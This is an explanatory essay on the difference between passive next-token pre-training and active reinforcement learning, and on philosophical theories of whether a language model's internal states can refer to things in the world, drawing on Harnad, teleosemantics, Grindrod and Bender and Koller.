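# Passive pre-training on stored data and active interaction as sources of grounding for large models

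## How does learning from a stored dataset differ from learning by acting?

In passive pre-training, a model learns from data that people have already chosen and stored, and its outputs don't affect what data it receives next. Large language models get most of their training this way, by predicting the next piece of text across a large share of what is on the web. In active interaction, a system's actions change its later inputs, and it learns from the results. An infant learns this way when reaching for a cup, as does a program that gets better at Go by playing it.

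The difference bears on an old problem in philosophy and cognitive science, which is what makes an internal state of a mind or machine about something. A person's thought of a cup is about cups whether or not anyone else interprets it. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree over whether any state inside a language model is about cups in that sense, and part of the disagreement concerns training. Perhaps a model that has only matched stored text has never had to get anything right about cups.

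### One step of next-token training

Language models train on a corpus, a very large stored collection of tokens, which are whole words, parts of words such as "-ing", and punctuation marks. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) report in *Speech and Language Processing* that the public corpus C4, a cleaned set of web pages, has 156 billion tokens of English, and that Dolma, another public corpus, which adds academic papers, code, books and social media, has three trillion. Before training starts, engineers select the text without any input from the model. They delete duplicates and run classifiers that score each document for quality, often by its likeness to Wikipedia or to books.

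The model is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights and written together as θ. In one training step, the model takes a context and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In Jurafsky and Martin's simplified example, the context is "So long and thanks for" and the vocabulary has four words, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". The training program then looks up the token that comes next in the stored text, "all", and computes a penalty called the next-token loss, which is the negative logarithm of that token's probability. Here the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. It would have been about 2.53 if the stored token had been "that", and zero if the model had given the stored token a probability of 1.

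The program then computes the gradient, which lists how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This gradient step pushes the score behind "all" up in proportion to 1 − 0.44 = 0.56, and pushes the scores behind the other three words down in proportion to 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. In practice, the program averages over many positions in many texts before it takes a step.

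The program then moves along by one token and feeds in "So long and thanks for all". It would have fed in the same words if the model had ranked "the" or "that" as most likely. During pre-training, the model always gets the correct history as input, never its own predictions, which Jurafsky and Martin call teacher forcing. When a finished model is in use, each token it produces joins the context for the next one.

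### One step of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, the rule by which an agent chooses its next action from what it has observed. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a chapter of a tutorial on the subject, explains a complete training program of 128 lines. The policy in this program is a neural network that turns an observation into a probability for each available action. The program draws one action at random according to those probabilities and carries it out in the environment, which may be a simulation or a physical place. The environment returns a new observation and a number, the reward. The program then repeats these steps with the new observation until the episode ends.

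The program then adds up the rewards of the episode and assigns the total to every action in it. When it has enough episodes, it takes a gradient step that raises the log-probability of each action in proportion to that total, so an action in an episode that earned 10 gets ten times the weight of the same action in an episode that earned 1. This is crude because an action gets credit for rewards that came before it. OpenAI's next version of the program counts only the rewards that came afterwards. After the update, the program collects a new batch of episodes from the environment with the changed policy.

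In this loop, the program learns only from a number summarizing what happened after its action, since it has no stored correct action to look up.

### The two objectives

Han, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *General Reasoning Requires Learning to Reason from the Get-go*, set the two goals next to each other. Slightly simplified, with D for the stored dataset and N for the number of sequences in it, they are:

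Passive pre-training: choose θ to maximise (1/N) Σ log p(x; θ), summing over the sequences x in D.

Reinforcement learning: choose θ to maximise Σ P(x; θ) R(x), summing over every trajectory x that the policy could produce.

A trajectory x is the full sequence of observations and actions in an episode, R(x) is its total reward, and P(x; θ) is the probability that it occurs when the policy with weights θ acts. For a text x, log p(x; θ) is the sum of the log-probabilities of each token given the tokens before it, so maximising it is the same as minimising the next-token loss.

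The weights θ appear in both lines, but in different places. In pre-training, they affect the score each sequence gets, while the sequences stay fixed. In reinforcement learning, they determine how often each trajectory occurs. OpenAI warns programmers used to ordinary losses that "the data distribution depends on the parameters."

Suppose a policy pushes a lever left with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2. A push to the right earns a reward of 1, and a push to the left earns nothing. In ten tries, the policy will push right about twice. If training raises the probability of pushing right to 0.5, it will push right about five times in the next ten tries, so changing the policy changes the data it learns from. The policy earns the most reward by always pushing right. Now suppose a model is trained to predict a stored log of ten pushes, eight left and two right. The log stays the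 same throughout training, and the model gets its best score by giving "left" a probability of 0.8.

The gradients of the two procedures have a similar form but differ in where the samples come from and how they are weighted. For pre-training, the gradient is the average of ∇ log p(x; θ) over the dataset. For reinforcement learning, the identity ∇P = P ∇ log P makes the gradient the average of R(x) ∇ log P(x; θ) over trajectories that the policy itself generates. The probability of a trajectory also includes the chance that each action has a given consequence in the environment. These chances do not depend on θ, so they drop out of ∇ log P and only the policy's action probabilities remain. The learner can therefore estimate the gradient from sampled trajectories without a model of the environment.

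The two updates differ in where x comes from and in the factor R(x). If x comes from a recording of someone else's actions and R is always 1, the reinforcement-learning update becomes behavioural cloning, which is training a policy to copy recorded actions by predicting them. If the policy generates x and R is still always 1, the average update is exactly zero, by a lemma that OpenAI proves, so a policy that treats all its own outputs as correct learns nothing on average. The direction of the update comes from the data in pre-training and from the reward in reinforcement learning, so practice teaches the policy nothing on average if the reward carries no information.

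Go programs have learned in both ways. AlphaGo, in 2016, first learned to predict the moves in records of human games and then improved by reinforcement learning. AlphaZero, in 2017, started from random weights, learned only by playing against itself, and became the stronger player. Han and colleagues take this as a reason to suspect that pre-training on text gives language models habits of reasoning that later training cannot undo. The analogy is suggestive but limited, because a computer can simulate entire games of Go millions of times without error, and most real situations cannot be simulated this way.

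### Three questions inside "passive" and "active"

Definitions of "passive" training vary. Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, call training passive when the data are "externally selected and curated rather than actively gathered by the learning agent". They apply the word even to robot models that combine vision, language and action, because these models train mostly on collected recordings, and any stage in which the robot acts for itself comes late and is usually much shorter. They point out that living organisms learn in the reverse order, acting from the start, and that humans add language to what they have already learned by acting.

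Han and colleagues also call internet text passive data, but they stress that it tends to give results without the reasoning behind them. Their example is "2 × 5 = 10" rather than "2 × 5 = 5 + 5 = 10". By that measure, a stored collection of worked solutions would be less passive than one of answers alone, even though a model would have played no greater part in gathering it.

The difference between learning from a stored dataset and learning by acting can be split into three questions: who chose the data, whether the learner's outputs change the input it gets later in training, and what those outputs are scored against. The table gives the answers for six common kinds of training.

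| Kind of training | Who chose the data? | Do outputs change later training inputs? | What does training score an output against? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text pre-training | Writers, then the engineers who collect and filter | No | The stored next token |
| Prediction of recorded video | Whoever filmed it, then the engineers who collect it | No | The stored next frame, or a hidden part of the recording |
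| Behavioural cloning | The demonstrators, and whoever kept the records | No | The recorded action |
| Preference tuning on a fixed set | Developers, who store pairs of replies with a judgement on each pair | No | Which of the two replies the judge preferred |
| Reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward | Developers choose the problems; the model produces the attempts | Yes | The result of a check, such as running the code |
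| A robot learning from its own trials | People set the task; the robot's movements determine what it senses | Yes, through physical effects | What happened, for example whether the cup left the table |

Preference tuning is training that makes outputs judged better more likely than outputs judged worse. Some versions draw new replies from the current model during training, and for those the third column would be "yes". A verifiable reward comes from a check rather than anyone's opinion.

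The columns can vary independently. For example, a language model could choose which stored document to read next based on what it predicts worst. Its outputs would then affect its later inputs, but its score would still come from the stored next token. In preference tuning on a fixed set, the model does not choose its data or affect its later inputs, but judges may have preferred a reply because it was true, in which case the score has some connection with the facts.

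A "yes" in the third column can also cover different kinds of change. When a model works on a mathematics problem, its output changes the text in front of it and, through the update, its later attempts, but the problem itself does not change. When a robot knocks a cup over, the next observation will show the cup lying on its side.

The rows for text and behavioural cloning are similar, even though one method trains a model to write and the other may train it to control a robot. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) built Gato, a single network that could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm. They trained it on 604 tasks much as one trains a language model, by converting all the data into flat sequences of tokens. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) explains that images become a sequence of patches of 16 by 16 pixels, text becomes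 ordinary text tokens, button presses and joint movements get their own tokens, and a separator marks where an observation ends and the action that followed it begins.

Data in this form are serialised, meaning that text, images or recorded behaviour are stored as sequences and fed to a model in an order that does not depend on what the model does. While Gato was learning from recordings, a poor prediction of a grip increased its loss but did not make it drop a block. After training, Gato's arm moves real blocks, and its next camera image depends on how it moved them. A system can therefore act when people use it without having learned by acting, and the table covers only how systems learned.

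None of this shows that passive training is worse. Pezzulo and colleagues think current AI has a lot to learn from animals, but they say it is unclear whether the mostly passive approach will ever reach a fundamental limit. They allow that passive and active learners could form similar internal representations of some things, such as space, in very different ways.

### The dictionary problem

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the psychologist Stevan Harnad (1990) gives the classic argument that symbols alone cannot supply their own meaning. He imagines somebody who has to learn Chinese using only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each unknown word is defined by more unknown words, so the search goes in circles and never reaches a meaning. This is very hard but perhaps not hopeless for a person who already speaks another language, since people who decipher ancient scripts do something similar,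 using their first language and knowledge of the world. Harnad thinks it is impossible for somebody learning Chinese as a first language, and he holds that a computer which only manipulates symbols by their shape is in the same position. People can interpret its symbols, but the meaning is then in the people. He proposed solving this by tying a basic set of symbols to what the senses pick out. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?*, a 2008 follow-up, argues that the circle breaks once enough of the defining words have meaning from some other source, and examines how large that starting vocabulary has to be.

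Harnad was writing about programs that combine symbols by explicit rules. A language model instead works on vectors, long lists of numbers, which training has shaped so that words used in similar contexts have similar vectors. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, accept that this makes the vectors less arbitrary than the symbols of older programs, but they argue that Harnad's worry still arises. The vectors capture patterns among words, and a model trained only on words may be no more able to connect them to the world than the student with the dictionary. They see this as a problem of referential grounding, the relation by which an internal state is about something in the world without relying on an outside interpreter. They set aside whether such a model understands anything or has a mind.

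People write about dogs and rainstorms because they have encountered them, so text carries information about the world, as Coelho Mollo and Millière observe in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, a 2026 blog post with the same title as their paper. A model trained on text receives this information indirectly, through the people who wrote it. But on the theory of content they favour, grounding also requires that training kept a state because the information it carries helped the system succeed, so a great deal depends on what counts as success.

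The robot succeeds when it lifts the cup, while a language model in pre-training succeeds when it assigns a high probability to the token that somebody happened to write next. A standard of success is world-involving if it depends on facts outside the dataset, such as whether a statement is true or a cup was lifted. The robot's trials plainly have such a standard, at least if its sensors are working. It is less clear whether passive pre-training has one, since it scores every output against a stored record. Coelho Mollo and Millière believe that tuning a model to give accurate answers supplies a world-involving standard, and they say, more tentatively, that predicting text may sometimes be enough.

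## What would make a standard of success depend on the world?

A robot that tries to lift a cup can fail, and whether it fails depends on the cup. But referential grounding concerns states inside a system, such as a pattern of activity in a network, and the robot's success does not by itself show that any of its internal states is about cups. Philosophers usually connect the two through error. A belief that today is sunny is false on a cloudy day, and a state that could never be wrong about the weather would hardly be a belief about the weather. Explaining what a state is about therefore requires explaining when it is wrong. Most philosophers in this debate look for that explanation in the past successes that led evolution, learning or training to keep the state.

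### Five relations called "grounding"

Researchers use the word "grounding" for at least five relations. Coelho Mollo and Millière illustrate them with a system's representation of a dog. Referential grounding connects this representation to dogs. Sensorimotor grounding connects it to the system's other representations of how dogs look, sound or feel. Relational grounding connects it to the representations of other words, such as "pet" and "furry". Two speakers achieve communicative grounding when they check that they mean the same thing by "dog". Epistemic grounding connects the representation to a store of facts about dogs. An early example of epistemic grounding is MYCIN, a 1970s program that diagnosed blood infections by searching a set of medical rules.

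Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding offers a way out of Harnad's dictionary, where words are defined only by other words, because every other kind of grounding connects words to something that needs a meaning of its own. Harnad proposed sensorimotor grounding, but a visual image of a dog is another internal state, and linking a word to it doesn't explain what makes the image about dogs. If someone replies that the image resembles a dog, they answer that the resemblance then connects the system to the world, and the link between word and image doesn't explain that connection.

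The same problem comes up with words, conversations and databases. Learning that bachelors are unmarried males helps only if "unmarried" and "male" already mean something. Two speakers can't agree on a use of "dog" unless each already has some representation of dogs. A rule in a medical database is a string of symbols, so someone who looks it up still has to interpret those symbols. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, regards the vector grounding problem as unsolved but accepts this part of the argument.

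### Smoke, fire and the problem of error

Coelho Mollo and Millière take two conditions for referential grounding from the philosophy of mind. One is that an internal state carries information about the thing it refers to. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it, so the two tend to occur together. The causal chain can be long, as when people who have never been near enriched uranium think about it because they learned of it from others, who had learned of it in turn.

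Representation requires more than carrying information, since every effect carries some information about its cause. A puddle carries information about rain, and a dent about a collision. If that were enough, nearly everything would represent something, and the idea of representation would no longer help to explain how minds work. Following the philosopher Nicholas Shea, Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore add that for a state to represent something, a system must use the state because of the information it carries. Smoke, for example, might represent fire to an animal that smells it and runs.

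Use still leaves no room for mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains why with the simplest causal theory, on which a state represents whatever always causes it. Joan sees a small fox and believes that there is a cat. Intuitively, she is wrong. But because a fox caused her belief, the causal theory implies that beliefs of this type are about "a cat or a small fox", which makes her right. Any apparent error would widen the content so that it was no longer an error. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, following Jerry Fodor.

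The other condition, selection, is meant to solve this problem by providing a standard of success that nobody had to set. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise. Hearts exist today because earlier hearts kept animals alive by pumping, so their function is to pump blood, not to make noise. A damaged heart that can no longer pump still has that function but fails to perform it.

Internal states can have functions in the same way. Some neurons in the visual cortex fire when an edge is in view, and evolution kept them because information about edges helped animals find food and get around. In the Kanizsa illusion, people see a triangle whose sides are mostly missing from the page. The neurons fire where there is no edge, and since their function is to detect edges, they misrepresent what is there.

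Under these conditions together, a state is about something if it carries information about that thing and selection kept the state because carrying that information helped the system. Theories of this kind are called teleosemantics. They do not require a state to be right most of the time. An animal's predator alarm may nearly always be false and still be worth keeping, because missing a single predator can be fatal. Frequent falsehoods in a language model's output therefore do not prove that its states are about nothing.

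### The frog and the pellet

The standard test case is a frog that shoots out its tongue when something small and dark moves past. The sight produces an internal state in the frog, which triggers the snap. The frog also snaps at air-gun pellets. On the simplest causal theory, its state is then about "a fly or a pellet", so it has made no mistake. Natural selection seems to give a better answer. Earlier frogs survived because snapping caught flies, not pellets, so a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake.

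Whether the frog misrepresented the pellet is harder to settle. Where frogs evolved, flies were both food and small, dark, moving things, so all three descriptions fit the occasions when snapping helped frogs survive. If the frog's state is about flies or food, it misrepresented the pellet, but if the state is about small, dark, moving things, it represented the pellet correctly, even though the pellet wasn't food.

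PhilPapers' *teleological accounts of mental content* lists this indeterminacy as the main objection to teleosemantics, and according to *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, it did much to spread the suspicion that the project might be doomed. The objection is at least as serious for a language model, whose states can carry information about dogs only by carrying information about text that mentions dogs. If training kept such a state, a teleosemantic account has to explain why the state is about dogs and not about the ways people write "dog".

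### How the theories differ

The main theorists give different answers. In Fred Dretske's strict sense, a state indicates a condition only if the condition is certain to hold whenever the state occurs. Indication can therefore never be false, so to allow for error, Dretske defined a representation as a state that has the function of indicating something. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, he tested this on ocean bacteria that cannot live in oxygen-rich water. Tiny magnets inside them pull them along the earth's magnetic field, down towards sediment with little oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to their deaths. Dretske had hoped this would be a natural example of a mistake, but he saw that the case was ambiguous. The magnets have failed if their function is to indicate safe sediment, but they have worked perfectly if it is to indicate the local magnetic field.

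In 1986 Dretske proposed that learning could settle whether a creature's state is about a distant thing or the nearby signs of it. If the creature can keep learning new signs of the same thing, its state can't be about any fixed list of signs, because the list can always grow. Philosophers still dispute whether this works. The proposal also seems to rule out misrepresentation in perceptual systems that animals are born with, and by 1988 Dretske appears to have dropped learning as a requirement for content in general. He still held that a state needs a history of learning, such as learning from rewarded actions, before its content can explain what an animal does.

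A text-trained model's information about dogs comes from millions of different sentences, but always through text. It is unclear whether Dretske would have counted these sentences as many routes to dogs or as one.

Ruth Millikan paid more attention to what happens after a state occurs. On her theory, a representation stands between a producer, which makes it, and a consumer, which responds to it. For example, when a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive. Diving helped their ancestors when a slap coincided with danger at that place and time, so the slap is about danger there and then. Slaps only had to coincide with danger often enough to make diving worthwhile, even if some were false alarms.

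In the frog, the visual system is the producer and the prey-catching system is the consumer. The prey-catching system persisted because it fed frogs, and it fed them in the usual way only when the state produced by the visual system coincided with food. Millikan concludes that the state is about frog food. Her theory rules out the light reflected from the fly and the image on the retina as what the state is about, since neither feeds a frog.

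Paul Pietroski invented a species, the kimu, to illustrate a drawback of Millikan's theory. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that occurs in response to red. The mutants enjoy this state, so every morning they climb a hill to see the sunrise or some red flowers. This keeps them away from predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. Pietroski thinks the state is plainly about red, but on Millikan's theory it is about the absence of predators, even if the kimu know nothing about predators.

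Karen Neander objected that Millikan's method makes content far too specific. An infected fly doesn't help a frog, and neither does a healthy fly with a crow beside it, so the frog's state would have to be about uninfected food with no crow nearby. Millikan replied that a frog's eyes pick up nothing that would distinguish these cases, so its visual system can't have the function of detecting them. Neander's own theory ties the content of a perceptual state to what the perceptual system has the function of responding to, which for the frog is something small, dark and moving.

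The theorists also disagree about which processes can give something a function. Under Neander's 1991 definition, which she wrote for physiology, an item's function is what earlier items of the same type did that caused natural selection to favour a genotype. A neural network has no genotype, so what it learns could not have functions under such a definition. Millikan and David Papineau also accept functions that come from learning, and Justin Garson argues that keeping some items and discarding others is selection even when nothing reproduces. Training a network by gradient steps resembles Garson's kind of selection more than it resembles breeding, though the steps adjust a single network rather than select from a population of networks.

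Shea's version suits AI best. He counts learning from feedback among the processes that fix functions, and he lets structural resemblance between states and the world play a part alongside information. Coelho Mollo and Millière draw on him in a thought experiment they call Swamp LLM. Suppose the random weights of a new network happen to match those of a fully trained model exactly. The two networks would give identical replies, but the untrained network's states would not be about anything, because no process had kept them for any reason. A short period of training would begin to give them content.

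This is a drawback of the theory, since no test of the two networks' behaviour or wiring could reveal the difference. It also means that finding an internal state that tracks the world is not enough to establish that a model is grounded, because one also needs to know why training kept that state.

None of this requires a body. Under teleosemantics, a system's activity matters if its results explain why the system's states persist. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that a language model attached to a robot gains no new content just because the robot moves. The results of those movements would have to change the model.

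### The functions of a language model

To apply the test to language models, Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish proximate from ultimate functions. A language model's proximate function is to predict the next token, and its success depends only on the text. An ultimate function is a broader task that the model carries out by predicting tokens, such as describing things accurately or solving a practical problem. Suppose a stored document says that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. A model that predicts "Rome" has performed its proximate function but failed to describe the world accurately, if that is one of its ultimate functions.

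An ultimate function of this kind would supply a standard of success that depends on the world. But a model does not acquire such a function just because its developers want accurate text. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a theory meant to explain where content first comes from would be circular if its functions depended on someone's intentions, since intentions already have content. Teleosemantics therefore requires accuracy to be part of why training kept the states it did, and Coelho Mollo and Millière believe it can be.

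In their view, human involvement does not rule this out, because how a state came to have content is a separate question from whether it has any. A person's idea of uranium comes from other people's ideas of uranium, but it is still an idea of uranium even when no one else interprets it. They think a model's states could depend on people in the same way.

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, doubts that learning to predict text could give a model a function that involves the world. If a model were trained on a large body of text in a sophisticated artificial language where no expression refers to anything, it would probably predict the text very well and write more that fitted the pattern. Good prediction therefore doesn't require states about the world. The example doesn't settle whether a model might acquire such states when its text does describe something.

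### Borrowing reference from other speakers

Grindrod thinks a model's words could have meaning even if its internal states have no content of their own. An ant that happens to trace "Nero played while Rome burned" as it crawls over sand hasn't said anything about Nero, because its marks only look like words in a language. A person who repeats the sentence after hearing it in a history lesson does say something about him, despite never having met him either, because the person's words belong to an existing language.

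On this approach, language models resemble the person more than the ant. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen defend a view of this kind using semantic externalism, the thesis that the meaning of a speaker's words depends partly on facts outside the speaker, such as how a community has used those words. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever likewise warn that inspecting an AI system's inner workings may not settle what its outputs mean.

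Grindrod develops the idea using Gareth Evans's account of names. According to Evans, a community maintains a practice for each name, including a body of information about whoever or whatever bears it. Some speakers are producers, who can recognise the bearer, interact with it and add new information. Others are consumers, who have only picked up the information in circulation. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle" and can still use it to talk about Aristotle. Grindrod argues that a language model is also a consumer, because it has absorbed a great deal of the information that goes with names. Unlike human speakers, it is never a producer of any name.

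If this is right, a model's words can refer even if the model never acts in the world, but somebody must have dealt with the things named. Without such producers, there would be no practice for the model to join.

The main obstacle is intention. In Saul Kripke's theory of names, reference passes along a chain from speaker to speaker, but each speaker has to intend to refer to the same thing as the speaker before. Otherwise, someone who named a dog after Fidel Castro would refer to the Cuban leader whenever they used the dog's name. If a model needs intentions before its words can refer, we again have to ask whether it has states with content. Evans's account also requires an intention to take part in a particular naming practice, so Grindrod has to modify it. One replacement for that intention, which Grindrod takes from Eliot Michaelson, is to let later conversation settle what an earlier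 word referred to. If a model writes "bank" and the exchange goes on to fishing, the word meant the side of a river. That may resolve some ambiguities, but it is odd if readers had already understood the word correctly when they read it.

Grindrod also offers a way for a model's words to have meaning without intentions, based on Millikan's theory of language. Speakers keep reproducing a word because using it has served both them and their hearers, and this history gives the word its function. A new use is meaningful if that function helps explain why the word appeared again. Grindrod thinks a large model meets this condition, because it has become sensitive to why people use a word where they do, but that a program that picks each word based only on the previous one does not. Yet even the simple program chooses words that people found useful in those positions, so the difference between the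 two looks like one of degree. Grindrod also accepts that a model's use of a word has a different explanation from a person's.

Borrowed reference is also limited because it could make a model's outputs meaningful without grounding the vectors inside it. Printed sentences, for example, have meaning because of the language they belong to, but nobody concludes that the paper they are printed on has states that are about anything.

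### Meaning as inferential role

Another group of theories explains meaning without any link to things. In inferential-role semantics, the meaning of an expression lies in the inferences that connect it to other expressions. To grasp "and" is to know that "it is cold" and "it is wet" together imply "it is cold and wet", which in turn implies each of them. Similarly, anyone who understands "larger" will infer from "A is larger than B" that B isn't larger than A.

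This suits language models well, since text shows relations between expressions more plainly than anything else. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill in support of the suggestion that similarities among a model's vectors partly reflect conceptual structure and inferential roles. Grindrod describes a well-known 2013 finding that the step from the vector for "man" to the vector for "woman" had roughly the same direction and length as the step from "king" to "queen", although nobody had labelled any word as masculine or feminine. Later studies trained small classifiers on the vectors inside BERT, an early language model, and found that the vectors carried information about parts of speech and which expressions referred to the same thing.

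If meaning consists only of inferential role, it requires neither activity nor a standard of success that depends on the world. For example, a model that inferred that some bachelor was married would be wrong about "bachelor", and it could be corrected without contact with any bachelor.

Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this for "and" but for very few other words. They think "and" is special because it doesn't stand for anything in the world. For a word like "dog", a network of inferences seems to have the same problem as Harnad's dictionary. Similarly, a table of distances between unnamed towns fixes the shape of a map but not which country it shows. Someone with an atlas could find a country that fits, but would still have to explain why the fit makes the table about that country. Defenders can reply that meaning never required anything beyond the network. Experiments on language models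 are unlikely to settle this disagreement, because it is about what meaning is.

### Content is less than understanding

A state can have content without belonging to anything that understands or is conscious. Neurons that detect edges represent edges, and nobody thinks a neuron understands what an edge is. Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only this kind of content for the states of language models. Grindrod notes that two famous arguments about computers differ on this point. John Searle argued that running a program is not enough for understanding, using the example of a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Harnad asked the separate question of what it takes for symbols to mean anything.

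In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's blog post, Wolfgang Stegemann objects that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it, and that adding more causes changes nothing. Coelho Mollo and Millière could agree, since they deny that correlation is enough for content or that content is enough for understanding. Another commenter, Wojciech Kryszak, raises the harder case of a PID controller, a simple device that holds something like a temperature or a speed at a set value. Engineers tune it until it guides a machine successfully, so its states might also have content by the test of selection. A supporter of teleosemantics can accept this, but then having content is a modest achievement, and showing that a language model has it would reveal little about how the model's abilities compare with a person's.

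Even if a model's states have content, that content may not match any human concept. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that it could be partly or wholly "alien", because the training that preserved the states differs so much from human learning. A state preserved because it helps with prediction might track a feature of the world that people have no word for.

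## Does next-token prediction score a model against the world or only against the text?

During pre-training, a language model can lower its loss only by matching stored text more closely. If most of the text on some question is wrong, training pushes the model towards the wrong answer. This follows from a short piece of mathematics, and it is the core of the case that passive pre-training has no standard of success that involves the world.

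### The best possible predictor copies the text

Take a context that occurs many times in the dataset. Let q(v) be the proportion of those times that the token v comes next, and let p(v) be the probability that the model gives to v. The average next-token loss in this context, also called the cross-entropy, is then:

−Σ q(v) ln p(v) = −Σ q(v) ln q(v) + Σ q(v) ln [q(v)/p(v)]

The sum just after the equals sign is the entropy of the text, which is large when many different tokens follow the context. It doesn't depend on the model, so training can't change it. The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the text. It is never negative, and it is zero only when p(v) equals q(v) for every token. The loss is therefore lowest when the model gives each token exactly its probability of following that context in the dataset.

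Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025) note in *I Predict Therefore I Am* that with enough data, a flexible enough network and successful optimisation, a model's predictions converge to the "true conditional distribution", where "true" means true of the text.

Suppose 80% of the texts about how long swallowed chewing gum stays in the body give the false answer "years" and 20% give the true answer "days". The table shows four models' average loss in nats (the unit used with natural logarithms).

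| Probability of "years" (false) | Probability of "days" (true) | Average loss | Divergence from the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.43 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 3.69 | 3.19 |

The model that is nearly certain of the true answer has by far the highest loss. Near-certainty in the false answer also gives a higher loss than matching the frequencies in the text. If those frequencies were reversed, the best model would give the true answer a probability of 0.8, because the best prediction depends on how often each answer appears in the text, not on how digestion works.

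Predicting the truth increases a model's loss only where the text departs from it, and on many subjects, such as the capital of France, people nearly always write what is true. The formula also doesn't fully determine what a model predicts, because most long contexts occur only once. For those contexts, the only frequency to copy is a 1 for whatever token came next, and the model's predictions in a new context depend on how it generalises from other texts.

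### Reliable authors and regular mistakes

A context also contains clues about who is writing. Suppose that of 100 texts about gum, 20 are reference works, 18 of which give the true answer, and 80 are forum posts, 2 of which do. The overall proportions are the same as before. A model that can tell the two kinds of text apart minimizes its average loss by giving the true answer a probability of 0.9 in reference works and 0.025 in forum posts, which lowers the loss from 0.50 to about 0.16. Training to reduce this loss therefore favors learning both the true answer and where it tends to appear. Someone who wants the true answer can ask the model to continue an encyclopedia entry.

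But the model has learned which answer goes with which kind of writing. It still scores best on forum posts by predicting the false answer, and it would score best on a confidently wrong reference work by predicting the errors. The signs it relies on may also be poor indicators of truth. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) reviews earlier work in which models faced with conflicting claims followed the more formal or better-written text.

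Krestnikov tested whether training favours the truth when true and false answers are equally common. He generated 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equations and differentiation, and put each into the training text twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then measured the probability the trained model gave the correct solution, as a share of the total it gave that solution and every wrong one his program could have generated. A model that only matched frequencies would score 50%. When the errors were random, his model with 86 million weights scored 59.0%, a modest preference for the truth. Three smaller models scored below 50%, partly because they gave probability to wrong solutions that never appeared in the text.

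The preference disappeared when the errors followed a consistent false rule. In the main experiment, the correct solution's share was then 48.8% at the largest of these sizes and lower at the others. It fell short of 50% mostly because the false solutions were slightly shorter. In later tests with models of 418 million to about three billion weights, the correct solution's share went from 55% to 43% when the model could learn which false answer to expect.

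Krestnikov's initial explanation was that a model has to memorise random errors one at a time but can learn a regular error as easily as the truth. Two experiments meant to confirm this did not, and a model trained on a different single-rule error slightly favoured the truth. He also warns that comparing the correct solution with only one wrong one exaggerates the effect, because a model can spread its probability over many possible errors. By that comparison, the 59.0% model favours the truth in 87.4% of pairs. The models are small and the problems narrow, so the exact figures may not hold for large models. The results do suggest that a preference for truth at equal frequency depends on the mistakes being irregular, and popular misconceptions such as the one about gum are very regular.

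### The octopus on the telegraph cable

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a more general argument with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages over an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus, which can't visit or see the islands, taps the cable. It knows no English but is good at finding statistical patterns, and after a while it can predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

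The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how it worked, the octopus can only send the kind of praise that B used to send, since it has no idea what a coconut or a rope is. Then a bear attacks A, who asks how to use sticks as a defence, and the octopus can't help. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them, which usually concerns something outside language. The octopus has had access only to the expressions, so they conclude that it can't learn the relation.

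The bear attack is the weakest part of Bender and Koller's story. Two islanders might never have mentioned bears, but a model trained on much of the web has many accounts of bear attacks to learn from and can give sensible advice. Their claim is about meaning, though, and it allows for a system that gives good advice in words that mean nothing to it.

Their stronger point is that while the octopus listens, only B's next message can show that a prediction was wrong. After the octopus cuts the cable, A's replies depend on what the octopus sends, so it is no longer a passive learner. Even then, the bear can affect the octopus only through A's messages, which may stop.

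However, the messages also depend on conditions on the islands. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) works out what the next-token loss requires of a model when texts differ from one state of the world to another. Suppose it is wet on half of all days. B completes "the sand is" with "damp" nine times out of ten on wet days and one time out of ten on dry days, writing "hot" otherwise. An octopus that treats all days alike will give "damp" a probability of 0.5 and have an average loss of ln 2, or 0.693 nats. One that knows whether the day is wet will have an average loss of 0.325 nats. The difference of 0.368 nats is the penalty for ignoring the weather. Dalla Riva proves that merging states of the world that lead to different texts increases a model's loss by exactly this kind of penalty, called a Jensen–Shannon divergence.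 The penalty is zero only if all the merged states give the same predictions in the contexts that occur in training.

So the loss can penalise a model for failing to distinguish wet days from dry ones, but only because B writes differently on those days. Dalla Riva calls two states of the world linguistically equivalent if no text could tell them apart, and merging such states doesn't increase the loss. If a crab lives under a rock that neither islander ever turns over, the octopus can ignore it and predict their messages just as well. Dalla Riva adds that a creature with other senses might distinguish states that text can't.

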